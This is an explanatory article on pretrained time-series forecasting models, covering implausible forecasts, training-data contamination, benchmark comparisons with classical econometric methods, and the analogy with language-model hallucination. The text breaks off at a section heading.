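# Implausible forecasts from pretrained time-series models, and the comparison with hallucination in language models

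## What are pretrained forecasting models, and when is a forecast implausible?

A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity in order of time, such as a country's monthly unemployment rate or a city's hourly electricity demand. Forecasting means estimating future values from past ones. For decades, the usual tool was a small statistical model fitted separately to each series. Since about 2023, companies and research groups have offered an alternative called a time-series foundation model, or pretrained forecaster. This is a neural network that developers train once on a large, varied collection of series and that users then apply to new ones. Its design draws heavily on the language models behind chatbots. The better networks match simple statistical models on average, but they occasionally produce a forecast that no informed person would accept. Some economists have likened these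 failures to "hallucination", the tendency of language models to produce fluent text that is false or unsupported, though whether the word fits is open to dispute.

### Context, horizon and distribution

Suppose a hotel counts its guests every month. Each year for five years, the counts have risen from about 400 in January to about 900 in August and then fallen back, and the manager wants a forecast for the coming year. The sixty past values that go into the model are the context. The horizon, written h, is the number of steps ahead, so h = 1 is next month and h = 12 is a year from now.

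A point forecast is a single number for a future month, such as 450 guests in February. A predictive distribution gives the probabilities of all the possible values for that month. Guerron (2026), in the slides *Chronos-2*, writes the forecasting task as finding p(x<sub>T+1</sub>, …, x<sub>T+h</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>T</sub>), the probability of the next h values given the T values so far. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, treat every method they review as a way to find this probability. Many models report only a few quantiles, and others draw a sample of possible futures. If the 0.9 quantile for February is 520, the model gives a 90% probability to 520 guests or fewer.

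Forecasters can get a point forecast from a distribution in more than one way, and the choice can matter a good deal. Suppose a model draws 100 possible values for February, 99 of them about 450 and one 45,000. The median is about 450, but the single stray draw raises the mean to about 896, a figure more typical of August. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, took the mean of the draws in their tests on US economic data.

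### How a pretrained forecaster works

Developers begin by gathering time series from energy, transport, retail, web traffic, finance and other fields, often totaling billions of values. Real series are scarce compared with text, so they add artificial ones. To train Chronos-2, Amazon's current model, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) generated random trends, cycles and noise, then mixed them so that some series moved together and others followed with a delay.

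During training, a program hides the later part of a series and the network forecasts it from the earlier part. The program then measures the error and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating this process a very large number of times. Nobody has to label the data, because the hidden values are the correct answers.

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture of language models. A transformer for text works on words or pieces of words. For a time series, the usual substitute is the patch, a short block of consecutive values. In an example from Carriero and colleagues, the series 4.7, 4.76, 6.8, 7.2, 6.1 becomes the two patches (4.7, 4.76, 6.8) and (7.2, 6.1). The network rescales the values, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and computes how much weight each patch should get. This weighting step, called attention, differs most from older methods.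 A classical linear model has one fixed weight for last month and another for the month before, whatever the data look like. Attention recomputes its weights from each new context, as Chen and Wang explain, so the same network can rely on the value from twelve months ago in a seasonal series and on the recent slope in a trending one. This leaves no fixed coefficients to inspect or test.

The parameters, θ, are fixed after training. The model then forecasts from the hotel's sixty numbers in a single calculation, ŷ<sub>T+1:T+h</sub> = f<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>1:T</sub>), without fitting any parameters to the hotel's data. This is called a zero-shot forecast. The term comes from language models but has a narrower meaning here. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* that a language model can take on new kinds of task,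 whereas a pretrained forecaster extends only to new series. "Zero-shot" also means only that the user did no further training, and it is often hard to establish whether the series was in the original training data.

Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters, which is small compared with a chatbot. It accepts up to 8,192 past values and forecasts up to 1,024 future values at once. It can forecast 100 series in less than a second on a mid-range graphics processor.

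### The main families

Meyer and colleagues list 22 pretrained forecasters from leading machine-learning venues up to January 2026. Six families matter most here, because Carriero and colleagues tested all of them:

- Chronos, from Amazon, originally sorted values into a fixed set of bins and predicted the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. Chronos-2 works with continuous values and can forecast related series together.
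- Google's TimesFM forecasts patch by patch and had about 100 billion time points in its training data. The newest version dates from 31 August 2026, when Google Research's *TimesFM-3* announced it; *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a comparison with classical models, puts its size at 330 million parameters.
- Moirai is Salesforce's family. The current version, which *Moirai 2.0* (2025) describes, is a redesign about one-thirtieth the size of the best first-generation model.
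- Lag-Llama adapts the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 language model and has only about 2.5 million parameters. It dates from February 2024, and the survey of newer generations in Carriero and colleagues includes no successor.
- TimeGPT is a commercial model from the company Nixtla. Nixtla's *TimeGPT 2.1* introduced the latest version, the first in the family to handle several variables jointly.
- Tiny Time Mixers, from IBM, started at about a million parameters and use simpler layers in place of a transformer. The third generation, TTM-r3, came out in 2026, as IBM Research reported in *IBM’s newest time-series models cover a full range of enterprise prediction tasks*.

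Carriero and colleagues ran their main comparison largely on models from 2024, and tested Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 separately.

### What the models have to beat

Forecasters compare every model with a benchmark, such as a trivial rule, because a forecast error means little on its own. An error of 50 guests is poor if the benchmark would have missed by 10, but good if it would have missed by 200.

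The simplest benchmark repeats the last observed value for every future period. The "seasonal naive" forecast copies the value from the same season one cycle earlier, so next August gets last August's count. Ansari and colleagues report each model's average percentage improvement over the seasonal naive forecast. Both rules can only produce values that have already appeared in the series.

Economists usually start from the AR(1), which predicts the next value as a constant plus a multiple of the last one. For an unemployment rate, the fitted rule might be 1 + 0.8 × (last value). If the rate is now 8%, the rule gives 7.4% for next month and 6.92% for the month after, and later forecasts drift towards the long-run average of 5%. As long as the multiple lies between 0 and 1, the forecasts stay between the last value and the long-run average, so they can be badly wrong but are rarely implausible.

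A vector autoregression extends the idea to several series at once. For example, inflation, output growth and the interest rate can each depend on the recent past of all three. The number of coefficients grows fast as variables are added. With 120 variables and six past months of each, a single equation has 721 coefficients, but twenty-five years of monthly data contain only 300 observations. The Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) addresses this by pulling the coefficients towards simple defaults. In the version that Carriero and colleagues use, the default weight is zero on every other variable. On a series' own last value, it is one if the series tends to wander and zero if it tends to return to an average. The estimates move away from these defaults only as far as the data support it.

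The factor model serves the same purpose by condensing the whole set of series into one or a few summary series, then forecasting each variable from its own past and those summaries. In economic data, the summaries tend to follow the general state of the economy.

Carriero and colleagues compare a model with a benchmark using the relative root mean squared forecast error (relative RMSFE), which is the square root of the ratio of the model's sum of squared errors to the benchmark's. A value below 1 means the model beat the benchmark. For example, if a pretrained model misses by 1, 1 and 7 guests over three months, and the AR(1) misses by 3 each month, the sums of squares are 51 and 27. The relative RMSFE is √(51/27), or about 1.37, so the pretrained model loses, even though both models missed by 3 guests on average and the pretrained one was closer in two of the three months. The measure is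 sensitive to rare bad forecasts because squaring gives large errors more weight.

### Wrong forecasts and implausible ones

In January 2020, a sensible forecast of the hotel's guests for April would have been about 600. Suppose the pandemic then closed hotels and only five guests came. The forecast would have been wrong, but nobody could have known that in January. If a model using only the past counts had forecast five guests, its forecast would have been exactly correct. The manager should still have rejected it in January, because nothing in those counts supported it.

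A forecast is wrong if the outcome contradicts it, and implausible if an informed person could reject it when it was made, based on the history of the series and whatever else was known about it. A forecast can be either one without the other. Plausibility also changes with the news. Once the government had announced the closures, a forecast of five guests was reasonable and a forecast of 600 was not.

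Carriero and colleagues clearly mean implausible forecasts when they call some "patently unreasonable" and add that a user would disregard them automatically. But they identify these forecasts by relative RMSFE, which can't be calculated without the outcomes. A very high ratio strongly suggests an absurd forecast but doesn't prove it. If a series barely moves and the AR(1) misses by 0.01, a model that misses by 0.05 has a ratio of 5, even though its forecasts would look normal on a chart.

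Implausible forecasts come in three kinds, and the hotel can supply an example of each.

An out-of-range forecast has a level or a jump far beyond what the history makes credible. An example is a forecast of 45,000 guests in a month for a hotel that has never had more than 930. A jump alone can make a forecast out of range, even if the series has reached that level before. If an interest rate has stood near 4% for a year, the fact that it reached 9% decades ago does little to make a forecast of 9% for next month credible.

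A wrong-pattern forecast consists of ordinary values in an arrangement that the context does not support. Suppose the model forecasts 890 guests for February and 410 for August. The hotel has often had both numbers of guests, but never in those months. The forecast of 896 February guests in the averaging example is also a wrong-pattern forecast, even though the stray draw behind it was out of range. Wrong-pattern forecasts are the hardest kind to judge because support from the context is a matter of degree. Five summers of data are enough to establish a summer peak, but fourteen months might not be. Even the last-value benchmark produces wrong-pattern forecasts on a seasonal series, since it predicts a flat line where everyone expects a peak, though its user knows that in advance.

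A broken-relation forecast covers several variables and violates a known relation among them. For example, the model might forecast 500 domestic guests, 200 foreign guests and 900 guests in total for the hotel. Each figure is plausible on its own, but they can't all be right, because the first two add up to 700. A reader can see this without knowing anything about the hotel's past.

The three names keep these meanings from here on.

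### Where the comparison with hallucination comes from

Carriero and colleagues tested whether pretrained forecasters could replace the standard tools of economic forecasting, using 120 monthly US series. The best pretrained models came close to the BVAR and the factor model in overall accuracy but were more prone to "the occasional unreasonable forecast". They add in a footnote that some readers may not find this surprising, since language models sometimes "hallucinate" content that is irrelevant, invented or at odds with the input.

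The three economists make the comparison in a two-sentence footnote and do not argue for it. Later in the paper they use the word simply to describe forecasts, writing that combining a pretrained model with a BVAR reduces "the risk of hallucinations and other aberrant forecast behaviors". They do give reasons for considering the two kinds of model similar. Predicting the next value resembles predicting the next word, and one of the names they report for pretrained forecasters is "time series language models". The main difference they name is that words come from a finite vocabulary, while the values of a time series are real numbers.

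## Do newer models and cleaner tests show the same gap?

Carriero and colleagues found a reliability gap, in that pretrained models were more prone to unreasonable forecasts than the BVAR and the factor model. This finding rests largely on networks from 2024, and several developers have released stronger ones since. Their test may also have made the networks look more reliable than they are. US economic data are public and widely used, so a network could have trained on some of the values it was later asked to forecast, which would make badly wrong forecasts less likely.

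### How contamination flatters a model

Contamination means that a model's training data include the test data or something closely related to them. It is easy to avoid when a model learns from only one series, because researchers can, for example, fit the model to the years up to 2019 and test it on 2020. But a pretrained model has already learned from a huge collection of other series, and its users often can't tell which series it included or when they ended.

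Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the development of 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. Often, one team trained on a dataset that another used for testing. Lag-Llama's developers, for example, trained on a collection of Australian electricity demand data that the Chronos and TimesFM teams used to test their models on unseen data. Such overlap is hard to detect from dataset names because people rename, rescale and shorten datasets as they pass them on. The training data for Chronos include solar power output from every US state, and GIFT-Eval, a popular benchmark, tests models on solar output from Alabama. In documented cases, leakage between training and test data has improved scores by over 50%.

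A model can also score better because it trained on series that merely share a cause with the test series. Suppose a network has never seen the hotel's guest counts but has trained on counts from fifty other hotels up to the end of 2020. A researcher then gives it the hotel's counts up to January 2020 and asks for the rest of the year. If the network forecasts a collapse in April, it will score very well, even though the manager would have been right to reject that forecast in January.

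Rodrigo and Ortiz measured this indirect effect on public transport in Madrid in 2024, in an experiment that Meyer and colleagues describe. Two versions of a model forecast metro ridership, which neither had trained on. The first had trained on bus, road and train ridership up to the start of the test period, and the second had trained on the same series up to the end of the test period. The mean absolute error was 439 for the first version and 248 for the second, a reduction of about 43%.

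Almost all the training series in Madrid moved with the metro, which makes leakage easy. Meyer and colleagues therefore tried a harder case. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, only seven of them stock indices, and tested it on the S&P 500, which they had left out of the training data. In one version the seven indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other they ran through 2020. Up to 1 May 2020, the version with the later data had an average error of about 190, against 217 for the other, and its error was lower in eight of ten runs. After that date the two were practically equal, at 108.3 and 108.7.

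So the advantage appeared only around the crash. If large models behave the same way, contamination helps them most in the periods when forecasts made without it would be least accurate, and it hides some of their largest errors. The size of the effect in commercial-scale models is still mostly unknown. Meyer and colleagues propose testing only on data recorded after the newest training data of any model in the comparison. Another option is to test on artificial series generated after the models were trained, which none of them can have seen in training.

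### Leaderboards and their critics

Developers usually support their claims with public benchmarks, which combine a model's results on many datasets into one score. Google's developers report that TimesFM-3 ranks first among pretrained models on three of them, according to *Foundation or Formula?*. The better benchmarks try to keep test data out of training. GIFT-Eval, for example, provides a separate training collection of about 230 billion values, which TimesFM-3's developers used. This prevents direct overlap if all developers train only on that collection, but a shock that affects both training and test series can still leak information about the test data.

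The sceptics include statisticians who helped to build the older methods. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, grants that pretrained models make forecasting much easier to set up, but argues that no one has yet shown that they make it more accurate in general. He relies on a 2024 article by Christoph Bergmeir, who checked the reported results and found that the classical benchmarks were often badly implemented, selectively chosen or missing. Researchers would claim that a new network was better after comparing it with an untuned classical method, or after leaving out the combinations of methods that win forecasting competitions.

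*Foundation or Formula?* reports a large difference between two versions of the same benchmark, AutoETS. AutoETS is an automatic form of exponential smoothing, which forecasts from averages that give recent values more weight. On one group of seasonal series, the version in a popular Python package had an average error of 2.41, while the version in the statistical language R had 1.04 on the same data. A new model with an error between those two figures would have beaten AutoETS only because of a fault in the Python software.

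Whether pretrained models come out ahead depends just as much on which method they are compared with. On 1,000 monthly series from M4, a forecasting competition held in 2018, the same researchers scored each method relative to a naive forecast, with lower scores being better. AutoARIMA, which automatically picks a model from a family that extends the AR(1), scored 0.891. Four pretrained models did better: TiRex (0.855), Chronos-2 (0.860), TimesFM-3 (0.862) and TimesFM-2.5 (0.864). But the best competition entry, a combination of classical methods, scored 0.831. Nobody can rule out that the pretrained models had already seen some of the data.

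Hyndman also objects that one score for many datasets can hide wide differences between them. Suppose a chain owns twenty hotels, and the seasonal naive rule misses by 10 guests a month on average at each. Model A misses by 8 guests at nineteen hotels and by 200 at the twentieth. Model B misses by 9.5 guests everywhere. Dividing each miss by that of the rule gives these results:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
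|---|---|---|
| Hotels where it beats the other model | 19 | 1 |
| Median relative error | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean of relative errors | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Arithmetic mean of relative errors | 1.76 | 0.95 |
| Largest relative error | 20 | 0.95 |

Model A comes first on the win rate, the median and the geometric mean (the twentieth root of the product of the twenty ratios). The win rate and the median would stay the same even if model A missed by a million guests at the last hotel. The geometric mean would change, but so slowly that the miss would have to reach about 250 guests before model B moved ahead. A chain that has to staff all twenty hotels would probably prefer model B.

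### Artificial series

To avoid contamination, statisticians at Alexandria University generated their own data for *Foundation or Formula?*. They defined nine processes, including an AR(1), two seasonal patterns, a sudden jump in level, growth that flattens out, and demand that is zero in most months. For each process they generated 200 series at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 values, for a total of 7,200 series. Every method forecast the next 12 values of each series. The statisticians wrote down the main design and their expectations before producing any forecasts, then added more models and checks.

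Their main measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), a model's average miss divided by the average miss of a naive rule within the context. Among the six methods in the original plan, TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and one of the five classical methods had the lowest in each of the other 20. The statisticians also divided each method's average error by that of the best method in the same combination to show how far a method can fall behind. The table gives the results for nine of the fifteen methods in the enlarged comparison. Chronos-Bolt is a faster successor to the original Chronos, and Theta is a classical method that won an earlier competition.

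| Method | Geometric mean of the 36 ratios | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.12 | 2.18 |
| TiRex | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.13 | 2.22 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.14 | 2.75 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.30 | 3.06 |
| AutoETS | 1.31 | 3.50 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.35 | 5.70 |
| Theta | 1.48 | 4.69 |

On this evidence, TimesFM-3 is more dependable than any of the classical methods. Carriero and colleagues found the reverse for older networks. The other pretrained models are no more dependable than AutoARIMA.

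But a "worst case" here is an average over 200 series. If one forecast in 200 had an error twenty times the usual size, the average would rise by only about 10%, so an occasional absurd forecast could easily go unnoticed. AutoARIMA's worst ratio also comes largely from series with only 24 values, or two seasonal cycles. With so little data it fell back on non-seasonal models, while the seasonal naive rule used the correct cycle length, which the researchers had supplied. Without those short seasonal series, AutoARIMA's largest ratio in the original comparison falls to 1.62. In a further version, with randomly drawn settings, the classical methods had to detect seasonality themselves. The seasonal naive rule then lost its advantage, and the largest ratios for AutoARIMA and TimesFM-3 were almost equal, at 1.58 and 1.55.

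TimesFM-3's advantage also disappears at longer horizons. When the statisticians extended the horizon to 48 steps, AutoARIMA's worst ratio over steps 25 to 48 was 1.41 and TimesFM-3's was 1.80, excluding the process with flattening growth. The most striking failure in the study was on that process. Its longest series had levelled off near 200 before the forecasts began, and they stayed there, but TimesFM-3, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 forecast declines to an average of 128, 98 and 146 respectively by the last step. TimesFM-3's MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for the seasonal naive rule.

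All those average values lie within the range the series had covered on its way up, so these are wrong-pattern forecasts. A user who looked at a chart would have questioned them at once. They were also not rare, since the decline shows up in the average of 200 series.

### Data from after the models' training

Real series published after a model's training are another clean test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, gave thirteen methods data up to the end of 2025 and scored their forecasts against later data. The 2,254 series cover Wikipedia page views at three frequencies, hourly weather, hourly air quality, Danish electricity and daily exchange rates. Six of the methods were pretrained: two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TimesFM-3 and Moirai 2.0.

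Pretrained models had the lowest error on five of the seven groups. The best pretrained model's average error was 17% to 28% below that of the best classical method on the three Wikipedia groups, and about 12% below it on weather and air quality. Theta ranked first on electricity, but its lead over the top pretrained models was not statistically significant. On exchange rates, the test showed no difference among the thirteen methods, including the seasonal naive rule.

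These margins also depend on which model the pretrained ones are compared with. N-BEATS, a neural network that the researchers trained separately on each group, came within about 5% of the best pretrained model on weather and 1% on air quality. Three of the five wins are on Wikipedia data, which made up most of the original TimesFM's training collection. On identical series, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that the two TimesFM models ranked about half a place better than the three Chronos models on Wikipedia data, but only a tenth of a place better elsewhere. The effect is modest and has other possible explanations, but it suggests that training on earlier page views can still give a model an advantage when the test data is newer.

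The paper also wrongly says that all six pretrained models were released before January 2026. TimesFM-3 came out on 31 August 2026. The test is probably still clean for that model, because its documented Wikipedia data stop in November 2023, but this relies on Google's documentation, whereas the release dates of the other five are enough to show that the test is clean for them.

The study is large, but it reports averages and ranks, which can hide rare failures. On daily Wikipedia data, TimesFM-3 had a mean MASE of 0.689 over 500 series, compared with 0.928 for the best classical method. A single series with a MASE of 100 would add only 0.2 to such a mean, so TimesFM-3 could have failed that badly on one series and still beaten the classical method. Moghadasi and Ghaderi have released the error for each series, so anyone can check for such failures.

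The worst breakdown they describe came from AutoETS, a classical method. On two of the Wikipedia groups, its predictive distribution was so wide that its score was on the order of 10<sup>14</sup>, while good models scored below 1. The distribution also gave some probability to negative page views. The point forecasts were poor but finite, so a table of point-forecast errors would have hidden the problem.

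Harmless forecasts can also produce an extreme average error. One Danish series recorded hydroelectric output in an area with practically none, and the naive rule's error on it was about a billionth. Two neural networks forecast a small positive amount instead of zero. Because MASE divides a model's error by the naive rule's error, their scores on that series reached 60 million and 400 million. A search for implausible forecasts by relative error would have found these first, though they would not have mattered to anyone planning electricity supply. Moghadasi and Ghaderi excluded the series and relied mainly on ranks. Extreme errors on a series barely affect ranks, even when the forecasts are disastrous in practice.

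A smaller test in *Foundation or Formula?* comes closest to the setting in which Carriero and colleagues found the gap. Ten methods used data up to December 2024 to forecast the next 18 months of 101 monthly US economic series. TimesFM-2.5 had the lowest median MASE, 0.404, just ahead of AutoARIMA's 0.411. AutoARIMA had the lowest mean, 0.540, and TimesFM-2.5 came ninth with 0.608. This is the same problem as in the hotel chain example, although the differences between these two models were not statistically significant.

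TimesFM-3 showed a similar gap between its median of 0.426 and its mean of 0.607. A few series raised the mean because the model extended a recent movement, such as the fall in short-term interest rates after the cuts of 2024, far beyond what followed. Expecting further cuts was not absurd in December 2024, so some of these forecasts may have been wrong without being implausible. Still, Carriero and colleagues described the same pattern, in which the typical forecast is good but a few have large errors.

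### Forecasting economies outside the United States

The most favourable evidence for pretrained models comes from New Zealand. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) compares the original Chronos, TimeGPT and first-generation Moirai with ARIMA and with a rule that repeats the last value. The models forecast annual growth one quarter ahead, from 1999 to 2024, for the whole economy and three broad sectors. For primary industries such as farming, the root mean squared error was 4.12 percentage points for the last-value rule, 3.23 for ARIMA and 1.27 for the largest Moirai model. TimeGPT did worse than the last-value rule, with an error of 4.33.

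Moirai's results look almost too good, especially during the pandemic. In goods-producing industries from 2020 to 2022, the medium-sized Moirai model had an error of 3.78 points, compared with 10.98 for ARIMA and 14.52 for the last-value rule. Past growth rates contain no warning of a lockdown, so a model given only those rates should miss the first collapse badly. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues credit the patterns Moirai learned in training, but concede that the New Zealand series may have been in its training data. They report average errors by sector and period, but no figures for single forecasts.

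Moirai did far worse in tests at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. *Introducing BISTRO* (Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that Moirai's errors in forecasting economic growth one quarter ahead were on average 1.33 times those of an AR(1). The two studies prepared the data differently and covered different countries, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. But a model that is less accurate than an AR(1) across many countries is unlikely to be more than twice as accurate as ARIMA in New Zealand through skill alone.

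BISTRO is the BIS's own model. Its developers took Moirai, which had been trained on very little economic data, and trained it further on 4,925 economic and financial series from 63 economies. Its average RMSFE relative to the AR(1) was 0.79 for economic growth one quarter ahead and 0.85 for unemployment one month ahead. For inflation one month ahead it was 1.17, so the AR(1) was still better on that measure.

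In Koyuncu and colleagues' country-by-country results for inflation twelve months ahead, BISTRO beat the AR(1) in 32 of 59 economies. The median ratio of BISTRO's error to the AR(1)'s was 0.94, but a few bad cases, such as Sweden at 3.87, raised the mean to 1.03. (Their summary table mislabels the 1.03 as a median.) The original Moirai had a median ratio of 1.20 and a mean of 1.69, with a ratio of 9.17 for Italy.

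The paper's text mentions a few very bad forecasts, with ratios "as high as two", but its tables contain much higher ratios. For Austrian growth four quarters ahead, the ratio was 5.85 for BISTRO and 9.69 for Moirai. BISTRO's ratio for Austria was only 0.65 at three quarters ahead, and it would be odd for a model to get so much worse within a single quarter. Most of the test periods were also just one year long. A likelier explanation than absurd forecasts is that the AR(1) happened to be almost exactly right a few times, which would inflate the ratios of both networks.

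The BIS test was not clean either. The researchers held out 1995, 2005, 2015 and the years from 2023, but trained BISTRO on everything else from 1984 to 2024, so its training data for the 1995 forecast included 1996 and later years. In a separate demonstration, BISTRO predicted much of the persistence of US inflation in 2021, a period that was in its training data. Koyuncu and colleagues argue that a model that had memorized the series would have reproduced it exactly. Their argument rules out only perfect recall, because the stock market experiment showed that a network can benefit from overlapping data without reproducing it.

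### Where the gap has narrowed

The newest pretrained models have caught up with automatic classical methods, and often beat them, when forecasting typical series up to about a year ahead. Their advantage is smaller or absent against the best combinations of classical methods, and they have no advantage on exchange rates.

Progress on the worst forecasts is harder to judge, because none of these studies counted the forecasts that an informed person would have rejected. The evidence of real progress is strongest for TimesFM-3, but it comes from averages over artificial series and from short horizons. The model's large errors on US interest rates and the declines it wrongly forecast for flat series are evidence against such progress. There is little sign that the other models' worst forecasts have improved as much as their typical ones.

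The answer depends partly on which classical method is used for comparison. AutoETS can fail as badly as any network, so a comparison with it may show no reliability gap. But the seasonal naive rule and an AR(1) that returns to its average cannot forecast values outside the range of the data. A pretrained model can match the typical error of these simpler methods and still produce wild forecasts that they cannot.

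## Why can a forecast run far outside the range of its data?

The AR(1) usually stays in range because of a single number, the multiple it applies to the last value. Economists write this coefficient as φ. To look several months ahead, a forecaster applies the rule repeatedly, each time treating the latest forecast as if it were the newest observation. The repeated steps reduce to one formula:

forecast for step h = mean + φ<sup>h</sup> × (last value − mean)

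Suppose an unemployment rate averages 5%, the latest figure is 8% and φ is 0.9. The gap of 3 points shrinks by a tenth each month, so the forecast is 7.7% for next month and 5.85% for a year ahead.

If φ is 1.05, the gap grows by 5% each month instead. The forecast reaches 10.4% after one year, 14.7% after two and 61% after five, moving further from the 5% level rather than returning to it. Whether the forecasts stay bounded therefore depends on the value of φ. A forecaster who fits the rule to a short series that mostly rose can get an estimate above 1. This problem is easy to spot because there is only one coefficient to check.

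A vector autoregression (VAR) has many coefficients, and the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from all of them plays the role of φ. This eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which the fastest-growing combination of the variables expands each month. If it exceeds 1, the forecasts eventually grow without limit. When there are few observations per coefficient, chance alone can push it above 1.

### How a prior restrains the coefficients

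A BVAR's prior makes such accidents less likely by pulling the estimates towards safe values. The effect is easiest to see with one coefficient. Suppose the default is 1, the data alone give 1.05, and that estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The prior has a standard deviation of its own, λ, which sets how far the coefficient can stray from the default. The combined estimate is a weighted average:

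w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1.05, where w = (1/λ²) / (1/λ² + 1/0.05²)

With a tight prior of λ = 0.02, the default gets 86% of the weight and the coefficient is 1.007. The forecast for a year ahead, again starting from 8%, is then 8.3% instead of 10.4%. With a loose prior of λ = 0.2, the default gets only 6% of the weight and the forecast is 10.2%, so the prior has hardly any effect.

Carriero and colleagues set the prior's tightness by choosing the settings under which the model as a whole gives the observed data the highest probability. This normally works well, but very unusual data can loosen the prior just when a tight prior is most needed.

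### The failures of 2020

That happened in the spring of 2020, when US unemployment rose by 0.7 percentage points in March, about seven times its typical monthly change, and by 10 points in April, to 14.7%. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) fitted a Bayesian VAR to US employment, unemployment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. Only the last three of the 378 months showed the pandemic's extreme swings. When they treated these months like any others, the estimated λ rose sharply, because the model could only fit such large swings by changing its coefficients.

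Lenza and Primiceri then traced the model's predicted path for each variable after a surprise rise in unemployment. They left these paths out of the paper because the results were "explosive and unreasonable". The model's forecasts for employment, consumption and prices, given a consensus projection for unemployment, also became unreasonable. Both problems disappeared when they estimated how much larger than usual the shocks had been in March, April and May (about 17, 70 and 20 times) and gave those months correspondingly less weight.

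*Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (Schorfheide and Song, 2021) reports forecasts from a VAR of eleven US series, published month by month as the pandemic unfolded. With the spring data included in the estimation, the median forecast at the end of May 2020 put GDP more than 40% below its pre-pandemic level by the end of the year. With coefficients estimated from data up to January 2020, the forecast decline was about 20%. GDP actually fell by 9.4% in the second quarter and had returned to its pre-pandemic level by 2021.

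Even the version with undistorted coefficients was far too pessimistic, because most economic series are persistent. A well-estimated φ is therefore close to 1, and a forecast that starts from an extreme value stays near it. An AR(1) with a mean of 5% and φ = 0.99 that starts from April's 14.7% still predicts 13.6% a year later. Schorfheide and Song's VAR likewise predicted unemployment above 13% until the end of 2021, by which time the actual rate had fallen below 6%. The first version of their paper, Schorfheide and Song (2020), also reports forecasts of a negative US policy interest rate, which they recognized as unrealistic.

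The professional forecasters whom the Philadelphia Fed surveyed in spring 2020 expected a much faster recovery than the VAR predicted. From July 2020 on, however, the VAR was about as accurate as the survey, even though the model had not changed.

The economists disagree about the remedy. Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping March to June 2020 from the estimation. Lenza and Primiceri accept this for estimating coefficients but not for forecasting, because a model estimated without such shocks will greatly understate the uncertainty of its forecasts. When Schorfheide and Song tried the reweighting method, it gave similar point forecasts but ranges that turned out to be much too wide.

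Linear models with careful priors can therefore also produce out-of-range forecasts. But their users could trace these forecasts to a few extreme months acting on known coefficients, and correct the problem within weeks.

### Scaling the context

A pretrained model's parameters stay fixed, so new data can't corrupt them in this way. Extreme values in the context affect the forecast in other ways, starting with the scaling step.

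A network can't easily learn from series measured in billions of dollars alongside series measured in fractions of a percent. The program therefore converts each value x to (x − m)/s, where m is a typical level of the context and s is the typical size or spread of its values. The network forecasts in these scaled units, and the program multiplies the result by s and adds m. Chronos-Bolt uses the mean and standard deviation of the context, according to *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026).

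For the hotel with 400 to 900 guests a month, the mean is about 650 and the standard deviation about 180. If the network's output is off by 0.1, the forecast is off by 18 guests, which hardly matters.

Now suppose a clerk once typed 45,000 instead of 450. That one entry among sixty raises the standard deviation to about 5,700, so the difference between January and August shrinks to about 0.09 scaled units. An output error of 0.1 is then an error of 570 guests, which is more than the seasonal difference, even if the network is as accurate as before in scaled units.

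### Sorting values into bins

After scaling, the original Chronos sorts the values into bins, a step called quantization. The bins serve as the words of a language model, which Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, wanted to change as little as possible. Carriero and colleagues give the example of the series 4.7, 4.76, 6.8, 7.2, 6.1. With four bins of width 1 starting at 4, it becomes 1, 1, 3, 4, 3, which loses the difference between the first two values.

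Chronos sets its scale s to the average absolute value of the context, and sets m to zero. By default it has 4,094 bins, whose centres are evenly spaced from −15 to 15 in scaled units. The network gives each bin a probability, the program draws one bin at random according to those probabilities, and the forecast is that bin's centre multiplied by s.

If a series stays near 1,000 and moves by about 1 each month, s is about 1,000. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) gives the distance between neighbouring bins as 30s/(B − 1), where B is the number of bins. With 4,094 bins, the distance is 30,000/4,093, or about 7.3. Most of the monthly movements are lost because the values before and after fall into the same bin. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) gives the average squared rounding error as the squared bin width divided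 by 12. For this series, the typical rounding error is therefore about 2.1, twice the size of the monthly movements.

The bins also limit how far a forecast can go, because no value beyond 15 times the scale has a bin of its own. For the hotel, s is about 650, so the limit is about 9,750 guests. The original Chronos could not forecast 45,000 guests, but it could forecast 9,000 or even minus 9,000.

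This limit is too loose to keep forecasts plausible, yet some real series exceed it. Ansari and colleagues warn in the 2024 paper that a series with a strong trend could do so, and sudden movements can too. If a stock index moves by 0.7% on an average day, the largest fall that Chronos can forecast is 10.5%, about half of what the S&P 500 lost on 19 October 1987. If a spare part sold one unit in one of the past fifty months and none in the others, the scale is 0.02 and the highest possible forecast is 0.3 units, so the model can't predict a repeat of the one sale in its context.

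Ansari and colleagues report that Chronos-2 outputs its quantiles as ordinary numbers, without bins. This removes both the rounding error and the limit that bins impose on forecast values.

### Feeding forecasts back

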